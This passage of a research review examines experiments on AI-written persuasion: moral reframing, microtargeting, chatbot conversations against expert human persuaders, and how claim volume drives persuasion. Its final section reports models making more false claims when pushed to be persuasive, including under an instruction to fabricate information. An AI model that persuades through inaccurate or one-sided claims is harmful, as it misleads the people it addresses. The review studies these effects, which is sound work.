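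Since no campaigner would mismatch texts and readers on purpose, matching should be compared with sending everyone the better of the two texts. The fairness text moves the whole audience by an average of (4 + 2) / 2 = 3 points. Matching adds only 0.5 points to that, and it requires the campaigner to find out what each reader values.

Now add a generic message that moves both groups by 3 points, also an invented figure. The match effect splits into two parts:

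match effect = (matched − generic) + (generic − mismatched)
1.5 = 0.5 + 1.0

In this example, two thirds of the match effect comes from the wrong frame making the message less persuasive. If the generic message moved people by 3.5 points instead, the whole match effect would come from this loss, and a well-chosen frame would add nothing. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart if they compare only matched and mismatched texts.

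A match effect can be positive even when matching persuades less than sending everyone the same text. Suppose the loyalty text moves conservatives by only 1.5 points, so that they too respond better to fairness. Matched readers now move by 2.75 points and mismatched readers still move by 2, which leaves a match effect of 0.75. But sending everyone the fairness text still moves people by 3 points, more than matching does. Researchers usually report a match effect as a statistical interaction, which means that the difference between two texts depends on who reads them, not that anyone should receive the loyalty text.

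### Speeches fitted to moral foundations

In early 2023, Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write five short speeches in favour of climate action, one for each moral foundation. The prompts did little more than name the foundation. The fairness and loyalty speeches share an outline, and both describe climate change as "not just an environmental issue". The fairness speech then focuses on poor communities that bear the worst effects, while the loyalty speech focuses on protecting the people and places the listener loves. Since the speeches are otherwise so alike, a difference in how people respond probably comes from the frame. However, the frames overlap somewhat, because the fairness speech also emphasises the vulnerable, which is a care theme.

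In the first test, 192 people imagined five politicians giving the speeches and divided 100 points among the speeches according to how persuasive they found each one. They also completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. People who scored one standard deviation higher on fairness gave the fairness speech 0.25 standard deviations more points. The figure was 0.22 for authority and 0.17 for loyalty. Scores on care and purity made no detectable difference to the points people gave those speeches.

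This is evidence that people prefer matched speeches. Participants had to hand out all 100 points even if none of the speeches impressed them, and Matz and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's views on climate policy changed. They chose the point allocation deliberately because it removes differences in how much people support climate action to begin with, but it also removes any information about the text effect.

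In the second test, 196 people rated the speeches one at a time and stated how much they would donate to each politician's campaign, from $1 to $100. This time the analysis used political ideology instead of measured moral foundations, and compared the care and fairness speeches with the other three. A person one standard deviation more liberal would give about $2 more to a politician who used the care and fairness speeches than to one who used the others. The fairness and loyalty speeches produced most of this difference.

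In the last test, Matz and colleagues showed each of 320 people only one speech, based on either fairness or loyalty, because people who read five speeches in a row can see how they differ and may adjust their ratings accordingly. People still rated the speech as more effective when it suited their ideology, with a standardized effect of 0.23. The effect on donations was 0.08 and not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.14 to 0.30, which includes both zero and the 0.24 from the previous test, so the result fails to confirm the earlier donation effect but doesn't refute it.

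In this research, what people say about a message often differs from what they do after it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on charitable giving in which researchers varied a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality. The changes affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations. Persuasiveness ratings are useful for comparing drafts but are a poor substitute for measuring attitudes before and after people read the message.

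None of the climate tests included a generic speech. In a separate experiment, Matz and colleagues compared generic advertisements with ones that ChatGPT had tailored to each person's most pronounced personality trait. People who saw a personalized advertisement for a weekend in Rome would spend $117 more than those who saw a generic one, when it was the first advertisement they judged. There was no reliable difference for a pair of sneakers, so the only gain over a generic message came from matching a holiday advertisement to personality. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say in general whether their effects arise because matched messages persuade more or because mismatched ones persuade less.

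### Conversations fitted to a questionnaire

In November 2024, Crabtree and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with 2,877 American adults to measure the effect of text on an issue where people hold strong views. All participants first completed a moral questionnaire. One group then had a conversation of about six exchanges with GPT-4o, which argued for transgender rights and had each participant's questionnaire results in its instructions. The other group went straight to the final questions.

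Immediately afterwards, people who had talked to GPT-4o felt 3.9 to 5.2 points warmer towards transgender people on a scale from 0 to 100, depending on the statistical method. Their agreement with statements supporting transgender rights was 0.09 to 0.13 standard deviations higher, and their willingness to act, for example by signing a petition, was 0.23 to 0.28 higher. An index combining all three measures rose by up to 0.29.

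One weakness is that 12.2% of the conversation group dropped out before answering the final questions, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If the people who left were the ones the chatbot annoyed, it would look more persuasive than it was. Standard corrections for dropout hardly changed the results, but under a worst-case assumption about who had left, only the effect on willingness to act was still above zero.

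A week later, the researchers could reach only 1,155 participants. In their most heavily adjusted analysis, the effect on willingness to act had fallen from 0.23 to 0.04 standard deviations, and the effect on warmth from 3.9 points to 1.7. Neither was statistically significant. The estimate for attitudes barely changed, from 0.088 to 0.087, but with so few people left, its confidence interval also included zero. Most of the effect probably faded within the week, although the data can't show whether the small shift in attitudes did.

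These are effects of written text. The experiment had no conversation with a generic argument, so it cannot show how much of the change came from fitting the argument to people's values. The transcripts give some indication. The researchers had another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, score how much each conversation drew on each moral foundation. Fairness scored highest in about nine in ten conversations, whatever the participant valued.

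GPT-4o did adapt its arguments a little. With other scores held equal, it gave loyalty about 6 percentage points more weight for a participant with the highest possible loyalty score than for one with the lowest. For fairness, the difference was 26 points. Most people received a fairness argument with small adjustments, which is close to sending everyone the fairness text in the invented example. Participants who scored higher on loyalty, authority or purity also showed smaller gains in attitude, as expected if the chatbot was arguing mainly from values other than their own.

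Crabtree and colleagues then checked whether participants changed more when GPT-4o's moral foundations were closer to their own. In 36% of conversations, GPT-4o's two most prominent foundations were also the participant's top two. In 48% they had one in common, and in 16% none. Warmth rose about 4.8 points more in conversations with a full match than in those with no match. Since the average effect of the whole conversation was about 4 points, this would imply that conversations with no match moved people by only about 1 point.

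That would be a very large match effect, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The researchers did not randomize how well a conversation matched, which depended on the participant's values and on what the participant said. Because GPT-4o almost always argued from fairness and care, a "matched" participant was usually someone who already put those values first. The analysis adjusts for fairness and care scores, ideology, initial warmth and engagement in the conversation, but people who agree with a chatbot's moral outlook may differ from those who don't in other ways. A week later, the match made no detectable difference.

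### Framed arguments against ordinary ones

The best evidence on whether a model should be told to use moral reframing comes from a much larger project. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults held text conversations with one of 19 language models, each instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The three experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and produced 76,977 responses on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

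For each conversation, the researchers picked one of eight instructions at random. The basic one told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Six others each specified a technique:

- supply plenty of facts and evidence
- listen at length before arguing, as in deep canvassing
- tell stories
- show that other people agree
- connect the position to the person's core moral values, which is moral reframing
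- use the devices of parliamentary debate

The eighth instruction described all six techniques and let the model choose among them.

Asking the model for facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. The second-best instruction beat the basic one by 1.4 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing both did significantly worse than the basic instruction. A campaigner who had read the early experiments on moral reframing and told the model to use it would have been somewhat less persuasive than one who gave the model no advice.

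Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the amount of information explains much of this pattern. Instructions that led models to make more checkable claims also tended to be more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more attitude change. The newest version of GPT-4o tested made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to supply facts, and fewer than 10 under the other instructions. A chatbot that spends its turns drawing out and affirming someone's values has less room for facts. However, the correlation between claims and persuasion is based on only eight instructions, and its interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99. The extra facts were also less accurate on average.

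The same project shows how small the return to personal data was beside other ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Difference in attitude, in points |
|---|---|
| Newer instead of older version of GPT-4o | +3.50 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | +2.94 |
| Instruction to supply facts instead of the basic instruction | +2.29 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | +1.59 |
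| Personal data about the participant | +0.43 |
| Instruction to use moral reframing instead of the basic instruction | Below zero |

The figure for personal data is an average over several methods. In the simplest, the model's instructions included the participant's initial rating and their written explanation of it. Later methods added nine more facts about the participant, including age, party and trust in AI. These methods either trained models on conversations accompanied by those facts or used the facts to pick the most promising of several candidate replies. No method added more than 1 point. The average gain of 0.43 points has a confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64, so it is probably real, but about a twentieth of the effect of a typical conversation.

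Two smaller experiments from May 2024 had already produced similar results. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue against people's existing views on immigration (1,862 participants) and on politics in school classrooms (1,819). Some people read a generic message, while others read one that GPT-4 had tailored to them using a long list of personal details, including religion, income, occupation and party. Two more groups had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4, which either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change.

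The messages and conversations generally moved people by 2.5 to 4 points, except that motivational interviewing had no reliable effect on views about immigration. The microtargeted message was no better than the generic one. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 points or more between treatments, so a half-point gain like the one Hackenburg and colleagues found would have gone unnoticed. The two projects' findings on personal data are therefore compatible, but their findings on conversation conflict, since Argyle and colleagues found it no more persuasive than a single message.

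As a check, Argyle and colleagues had a model summarize the core argument of each text in a sentence, then compared the summaries. The microtargeted messages differed from the generic ones in wording and presentation but made largely the same arguments. This was good experimental design, because the researchers wanted to isolate the effect of customization. A moral frame, however, is supposed to change the reason a text gives for the policy. The experiment can therefore show that personal wording adds little, but not whether a different moral reason would add more.

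Most other comparisons with generic text have had similar results. Argyle and colleagues cite *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), in which Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts also found little gain from customizing messages. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025), a study with 4,955 participants, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4 write messages using the language and beliefs of an American political party. Overall, these messages were no more persuasive than those written without the role-play. This is evidence against the idea that a text persuades mainly by sounding as if it came from the reader's own side, though an overall average can hide gains among some readers and losses among others.

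*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested a more emotional kind of personalization. Parents read an AI-written letter about climate change, framed as coming from either their own child in the future or an unspecified future person. The two letters did not differ significantly in their effects on support for climate policy or on donations. Neither did significantly better than a factual report, which fits the finding that information accounts for much of the persuasive effect.

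A text can also appeal to practical interests instead of morality. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes*, by Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, reports three experiments, with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 American participants, that compared moral and nonmoral arguments with a control message. Both kinds of argument persuaded people, but the moral ones also made people see the issue in more moral terms, which can make them less willing to compromise. A moral frame is evidently not necessary for persuasion, and it may have effects that a measure of support for the policy doesn't capture.

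### What a wrong frame costs

The comparisons so far have been between tailored and generic messages. Testing whether mismatching does harm also requires a group that receives a message meant for someone else. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, included all three groups in two experiments on donations to cancer charities, with 658 and 642 American participants. GPT-4.5 and human writers produced short social media posts. Some were generic, and each of the rest addressed one of 24 audiences defined by age, sex, politics and religiosity. A "falsely personalized" post addressed the reader's opposite, so an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal written for a young, secular, left-leaning woman.

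Each participant saw six posts on one page, rated them, and could divide a bonus of ten cents between the charities and themselves. The table gives results from the second experiment. The ratings, from 1 to 7, are for the posts by GPT-4.5. The donations are the average share of the bonus each post received, for human and machine posts combined.

| | Matched | Generic | Mismatched | Matched − generic | Generic − mismatched |
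|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness rating | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 | −0.01 | 0.39 |
| Share of bonus donated | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% | 2.6 | 0.1 |

The match effect is entirely a penalty for the wrong audience in the ratings, but almost entirely a gain from the right audience in the donations. The first experiment doesn't settle the matter. Both measures showed a penalty and no gain there, with matched posts raising no more than generic ones. The donations are a noisy measure because there was a total of only ten cents to give and six charities to choose from. The ratings are more consistent, but they don't measure what people do.

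Caffier and colleagues fitted their posts to demographics, not to measured moral foundations. Still, a campaigner would most likely use politics and religion to guess at a reader's values. The mismatched posts also got nearly every characteristic wrong. An ordinary error, such as taking a religious liberal for a conservative, might reduce a post's persuasiveness less.

Research on moral framing has also found harm from mismatched messages. In *Green and good*, for example, Reinero and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,455 participants. Messages that appealed to a person's actual top moral value modestly increased climate concern and policy support across the political spectrum, but those that assumed the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

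Reinero and colleagues also found that most liberals and most conservatives put care and compassion first, which limits how much a campaigner can gain by matching arguments to readers' values. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 70% of an audience put care first, and a matched argument moves each of the other 30% by an extra 2 points. Matching changes the text only for that 30%, so the average gain over sending everyone the care argument is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points. Language models lean towards care when nobody names a moral foundation, so their generic arguments may already suit most readers.

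### Whether poor tailoring hides a real match effect

A defender of moral matching can reply that most of these experiments did not test it fairly, because age, income and party are weak clues to what a person values. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that some hard-to-obtain information might work better than the details they used.

The invented example shows how much difference a weak profile makes. Suppose the campaigner identifies each reader's group correctly with probability *p*, and errors are equally common in both groups. Readers then move on average by:

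3.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 1.5*p*

Matching yields 3.2 points at 80% accuracy and 2.9 at 60%, which is worse than sending everyone the fairness text. It does better than that only if the campaigner is right more than two thirds of the time. The match effect that an experiment would measure also shrinks, from 1.5 points with perfect information to 0.9 at 80% accuracy and 0.3 at 60%, so a study with weak profiles could easily miss a real effect.

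Information about a person's values helps only if the text applies it. Crabtree and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's questionnaire results and got a fairness argument nine times out of ten. Hackenburg and colleagues may have had a similar problem when they told models to use moral reframing. Their experiment compared instructions, so a poor result could mean that the technique is weak or that the models carried it out badly. Later models may be better at working out a person's values and arguing from them.

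A chatbot given only the basic instruction can still respond to what a participant says they care about. Part of the effect of matching arguments to people's values may therefore be present in both groups, and the comparison would miss it. If a model already appeals to people's values when they are relevant, instructing it to do so every time could easily make it less persuasive. The negative result for moral reframing, which measures the effect of instructing a model to use the technique, is consistent with this.

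These objections are reasonable, but they support the theory more than they help a campaigner, who can only use a match effect that survives inaccurate profiles and imperfect texts. The experiments with ordinary personal data suggest that very little of it does. Reinero and colleagues avoided the problem of weak profiles by tailoring messages to each person's actual top value, and the gain was still modest. At present, it seems most plausible that text written by a language model does persuade people, sometimes by a large amount, that fitting the moral frame to the reader adds between nothing and about a point, and that a badly chosen frame can reduce persuasion by at least as much. The upper end of that range is a guess, because none of these experiments on machine-written arguments randomly assigned readers to matched, mismatched and generic moral frames and then measured their attitudes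 to a policy.

### A design that would decide it

An experiment to settle the matter would need five groups. The first would read an argument based on the moral foundation its members rank highest, and the second an argument based on one they rank low. The third would read a generic argument, the fourth an argument using the single frame that works best on average, which is probably care, and the fifth something irrelevant. Comparing the first group with each of the others, in that order, would measure the effect of matching, the gain over a generic argument, the gain over the best single frame, and the effect of the text.

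The researchers should measure people's values days before the experiment. Participants who have just agreed that compassion is a crucial virtue may feel obliged to be consistent when a chatbot brings it up minutes later. In one conversation that Crabtree and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4o tells the participant that compassion is a virtue they hold. That reminder may influence the participant as much as the moral frame does.

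All the arguments should contain the same facts and be the same length, since information is persuasive in its own right. Before the experiment, readers or a classifier should score every text on all five moral foundations. Each foundation should have many texts, on several issues, so that the result doesn't depend on one good text. Each participant should see only one text, and the researchers should measure attitudes before, immediately after and at least a week later.

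The main obstacle is size. Suppose that, after taking account of people's initial attitudes, answers still vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* points between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers need roughly this many people in each group:

*n* ≈ 2 × 7.85 × 20² / *d*²

Detecting a match effect of 1.5 points would take about 2,800 people per group. Detecting an effect of 1 point would take about 6,300, and half a point about 25,000. Readers whose top value is care would receive a care argument in both the matched group and the group with the best single frame, so the researchers would have to recruit extra people who put another value first. Before that adjustment, five groups large enough to detect a 1-point difference would need about 31,000 people in total. Hackenburg and colleagues collected more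 than twice that many responses.

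## How machine arguments compare with human ones

Most of the experiments described so far compared one machine-written text with another. A researcher who wants to compare a machine with a person first has to choose the person. That could be someone who writes 150 words in an online survey for a small fee, a consultant who writes campaign messages for a living, or a champion debater, and a model may beat the first and lose to the last.

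The format of the exchange affects the comparison too. A person and a model who each write one 200-word message have the same space and about as much time as they need, but in a live conversation the model can reply within a second with text that would take a person several minutes to type. If a researcher generates many statements and keeps the best, as Nisbett and Spaiser did for their climate survey, the result reflects the researcher's selection as well as the model's writing.

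### Single messages

The first large comparison of machine and human policy arguments used human writers from the general public. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in late 2022 with 4,829 Americans.

In the first experiment, GPT-3 wrote 50 messages in favour of banning smoking in public places, and members of the public wrote another 50 from the same instructions. The human writers all supported the ban, and the author of the most persuasive message would win $100. Then 300 other people each read five of GPT-3's messages and chose the one they thought most likely to persuade, which produced a hand-picked set. The second experiment used the same design with GPT-3.5 and a ban on assault weapons. The table shows how much each kind of message changed readers' views, compared with a text on an unrelated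 subject.

| Policy | Model | Member of the public | Model, hand-picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban | 3.62 points | 3.36 points | 5.04 points |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.81 points | 2.35 points | 2.35 points |

A third experiment, which had no human writers, found an effect of 3.15 points across four other policies.

Messages from GPT-3 and from the public were about equally persuasive, but the experiments don't measure the difference very precisely. For the smoking ban, its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 points in the public's favour to 2.1 in GPT-3's, which is wide when the effects themselves are about 3.5 points. Hand-picking added 0.94 points on average, just short of statistical significance. Both kinds of message worked better on Democrats than on Republicans, and neither was especially good at winning over opponents.

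In late 2023, Hackenburg and colleagues set a higher standard by including messages from eight American political consultants in their experiment on GPT-4 playing a party supporter. The consultants wrote three messages for each side of three disputes: whether vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, whether deportation is a good solution to illegal immigration, and whether American elections are rigged. GPT-4's messages without the role-play beat the consultants' by 3.0 points when arguing for these statements and by 2.4 points when arguing against them.

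This lead came almost entirely from right-wing positions. GPT-4 was ahead by 4.1 points in arguing that elections are rigged, 3.4 points in arguing for deportations and 6.3 points in arguing against vaccine mandates. There was no significant difference on the three left-wing positions. All eight consultants were Democrats, because the researchers had trouble recruiting conservatives. The consultants' right-wing messages were as long as their left-wing ones, so they don't seem to have put in less effort, but they may have been worse at defending views they reject. Feinberg and Willer's volunteers had the same difficulty arguing from other people's values.

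GPT-4 and the consultants tied on the left-wing positions, which are the fairer comparison. The tie may still understate the consultants' ability, since they usually work in groups over weeks and seldom write in this format. Each position also had only three messages, so one weak text could shift the result noticeably.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the research available up to May 2025. Only seven studies met its criteria, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons, two of them from Bai and colleagues. On average, the models were about as persuasive as people. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

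The results behind this average differ a lot. About 76% of the variation between them was more than chance would produce, so models probably did better than people in some settings and worse in others. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed the type of model, the subject and the format together, the models' persuasiveness relative to people was 0.49 standard deviations higher in conversations than in single messages. But the same analysis implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. It estimates six quantities from only 12 results, and the researchers warn that it may reflect chance variation in them.

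A newer model has since slightly outperformed people in very short texts. Caffier and colleagues compared charity appeals by GPT-4.5 with appeals by two groups of people, all limited to 280 characters. The first group was 16 students and postgraduates trained in behavioural science. The second was 164 members of the public, who wrote their personalized posts for people like themselves and competed for $10 bonuses. On average, readers gave 14.2% of a ten-cent bonus to a post by GPT-4.5 and 12.7% to one by the first group. In the comparison with the second group, the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%. Readers also rated the model's posts as more persuasive, by 0.25 and 0.35 points respectively on a seven-point scale. Nobody in either group wrote appeals professionally.

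### Conversations with experts

The gap is much larger in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, conducted between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions before and after a typed conversation with a persuader. The persuader was a person or one of several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

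The human side included members of the public, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters who had competed at world championships, and 19 professional canvassers from a UK firm. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations before. They received the issues a week in advance, earned £140 an hour and competed for cash prizes. The debaters had about five practice conversations before they started. Experts could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

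The models moved people by about 14 points on average. They beat the debaters by 6.0 points and the canvassers by 5.9, and no individual human persuader did better than the models. The canvassers moved people by 6.9 points, a large effect by the standards of political persuasion, so weak opponents do not explain the models' advantage.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more than the control group. The model persuaded slightly more people to give, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts.

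This is strong evidence about money as well as opinions, though the sums were small and came from a bonus the researchers paid. The conditions also suited the models. The canvassers were probably more used to speaking, but here they had to type, and they could not paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied. The models had instructions to use the strategies that had worked best in earlier research, which were to supply facts on the policy issues and, for the charity, to explain what a donation achieves. Experts who speak face to face, or who already know the person they are talking to, might do better.

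Most of the effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, leaving the models 1.5 points ahead. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

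### Speed and volume

Hackenburg and colleagues tested two explanations for the models' lead. The first was that the debaters lacked practice against this kind of opponent, so the researchers coached them with a tool that let them practise against the model, review their past results and see what the model would have said at key moments. The second was that the models won because they wrote more and faster, so the researchers limited some models to roughly the length and speed of a debater's messages.

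| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Points behind the unrestricted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| Restricted model | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted model | 294 | Under 1 second | – |

The coached champion debaters were about as persuasive as a model restricted to writing short messages at a human pace. Coaching appears to have gained the debaters about 2 points, although the coached and uncoached figures come from different experiments. The models lost 4.2 points under the restriction, so length and speed account for a large part of their advantage. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't show which matters more.

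Length probably matters because it leaves room for information. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted ones made about 12. Participants rated the restricted models about 12 points lower out of 100, both for the strength of the arguments and for how much participants felt they had learned. Ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment were also lower, but only by about half as much.

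Across 13 groups of human and machine persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they found no detectable difference between human and machine persuaders. But they did not randomise the number of claims, and persuaders who make many claims may differ in other ways. If the number of claims does cause the effect, each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a listener cares about, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

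The last possibility is a concern for one-sided arguments, because a long list can look conclusive even when it leaves out everything on the other side. Accuracy seemed to matter little, since the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect that claims were made up when more of them were false.

Other conversations show the same difference in length. A researcher interviewed in UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) says that GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two by a human persuader. It also offered practical help, such as naming vegan brands, and agreed with people more often. The human persuaders were better at asking questions, but in typed conversations this doesn't seem to make up for writing less.

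Volume can't fully explain the model's advantage. The charity appeals were all very short, and the behavioural scientists' posts were slightly longer than GPT-4.5's, but the model still had a small lead. Better wording may make a single message slightly more persuasive, while the much larger gap in conversation depends on volume.

### Arguing back

A different explanation concerns the listener. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino and S. Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against whatever view the participant had stated at the start.

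People who believed they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many said this was because it has no real opinions or because its position is fixed in advance. Tomaino concludes that people saw little point in arguing with a chatbot, and that this left them more open to its arguments.

Since a model wrote the replies in both groups, the difference must come from what people believed about their partner. It is less certain that people changed their minds because they argued back less. The researchers randomised the belief, not the amount of arguing, and the belief could have had other effects, such as making the advice seem more impartial.

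Other research has not found that the partner's identity matters. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study in which a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about as much whether people thought it was a machine or a person. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, in Tech Policy Press, likewise reports little evidence that ChatGPT persuaded people because it was an AI. The findings may differ because the subjects do. Someone who believes in a conspiracy can be shown evidence, but there is no fact about when people ought to exercise, so the outcome there may depend on how forcefully each side argues.

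Reluctance to argue with a machine probably explains little of why the models were more persuasive than the experts, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants who or what they were talking to. Some may have guessed, since participants rated the restricted models as more human-like than the unrestricted ones. People may also argue back less because long, fast messages give them more points than they have time to answer. Persuasion usually fades sooner when people haven't examined the arguments, but the models' effect faded proportionally no more than the human persuaders' did.

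### How the language differs

Models also write differently from people. *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) used data from an experiment by the AI company Anthropic. In the experiment, people and Claude 3 Opus wrote arguments of about 250 words on 56 subjects, such as police body cameras and lab-grown meat. Claude's arguments were about as persuasive as the human ones, despite any differences in style.

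Carrasco-Farré measured the difficulty of the writing with the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

He measured moral language with a word list based on moral foundations theory, and sentiment with a list of positive and negative words. In the table, the rows for single foundations count words for the virtue, such as caring, but not words for its violation, such as harm.

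| Average per argument | Claude 3 Opus | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reading grade | 13.3 | 12.2 |
| Sentiment | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| All moral language | 12.1 | 9.9 |
| Care | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Fairness | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Loyalty | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Authority | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Purity | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Claude's arguments used about 22% more moral language than the human ones, and the increase was statistically significant for every moral foundation except loyalty. Claude used more moral language than people even when it was instructed to use logical reasoning. Its sentences were also harder to read, but the emotional tone was almost identical. "Suffering" appeared 111 times in Claude's arguments compared with 9 in the human ones, and "dignity" appeared 60 times compared with 9. People used "love" and "country" more often than Claude did.

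The significance tests probably overstate the evidence. All the word counts that Carrasco-Farré reports are multiples of three, and the 672 entries for Claude are three times the 224 arguments that 56 subjects and four sets of instructions would produce. This suggests that each argument appears three times in the data, once for each person who rated it. If so, there were only 224 different arguments by Claude and 174 by people, and the confidence intervals should be wider by a factor of about 1.7. The overall differences in moral language and reading grade would easily remain significant after that correction, but the separate increases in care, fairness, authority and purity would not. Longer texts also tend to contain more words from a moral word list, so a difference in length could explain some of the gap in moral language.

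Still, other comparisons gave similar results. GPT-4.5's charity appeals also used more moral language than those of either human group, by 0.86 and 1.09 standard deviations. The appeals were harder to read and, unlike Claude's arguments, more positive in tone, as one might expect of appeals for money. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-3's policy messages were about one school grade harder to read than the public's. GPT-3 almost never wrote "I" and tended to use "we", while people used "I" far more often and drew on their own experience. Readers thought that whoever wrote GPT-3's messages was better informed, more logical and less angry than the human writers, who seemed more inclined to tell stories.

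Readers noticed these differences but did not work out the cause. In Bai and colleagues' second experiment, about 5% of readers thought a computer had written the message, whether or not one had. A year later, participants in the consultant experiment were more suspicious but no better at telling the difference, since 22% suspected AI, compared with 25% of those who had read only human messages.

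### Whether moral language does the persuading

Carrasco-Farré cautions that these comparisons don't show that moral language causes persuasion. If moral language helped much, one might expect Claude to have beaten the human writers, but it only matched them. He suggests that the difficulty of the writing may have cancelled out the benefit of the moral appeal, which is possible but can't be tested with averages for two kinds of author. The charity appeals don't settle the matter either, because GPT-4.5's posts, which used more moral language and raised slightly more money, also had longer words, a wider vocabulary and a more cheerful tone.

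Readers' impressions of the authors give little support to a moral explanation. Bai and colleagues asked readers how moral the author seemed and found no significant difference between GPT-3 and the public. The model's persuasiveness was instead associated with seeming factual, logical and calm. This is also only a correlation, and GPT-3 is an old model, but the result agrees with the later finding about the number of claims.

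A proper test would randomly assign readers to one of two versions of the same argument, one with more moral words than the other. Both versions would have the same claims, length and reading grade. None of the comparisons between machine and human arguments used this design. The closest randomised evidence comes from the experiments on moral frames, which suggest that a moral appeal adds little.

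In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones based on facts, and the models outperformed them by 6.0 points. Persuaders chose their own approach, so this is not an experiment on values either. But the result makes it more likely that the models' extra moral language is a feature of their style rather than the source of their advantage.

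## False claims, missing counter-arguments and stock phrasing

Language models seem to persuade largely by making many claims, which people in a live conversation have little time to check. Some of those claims are false, and a text whose claims are all true can still mislead by what it leaves out.

### Accuracy in the most persuasive settings

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used software to check 466,769 claims the models made. It rated 81% of them accurate. Several changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

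| Change | Attitude, in points | Share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Newer instead of older version of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Picking the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on successful conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to fabricate information instead of supplying facts | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

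Instructions to supply facts and evidence also reduced accuracy. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time under that instruction and 78% under the others. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment and 72% and 82% in another. GPT-4.5's accuracy under the same instruction therefore differed by 16 points between experiments, which is a reason to distrust small differences between studies, but the drop within each experiment is more convincing.

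David Rand, one of the researchers, suggests in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that chatbots make false claims because they have to keep producing facts, eventually "run out of good ones" and turn to worse ones. The experiment with fabricated information also supports this explanation, but it is a weak test of lying because the instruction made only 2.5% more of the claims inaccurate.

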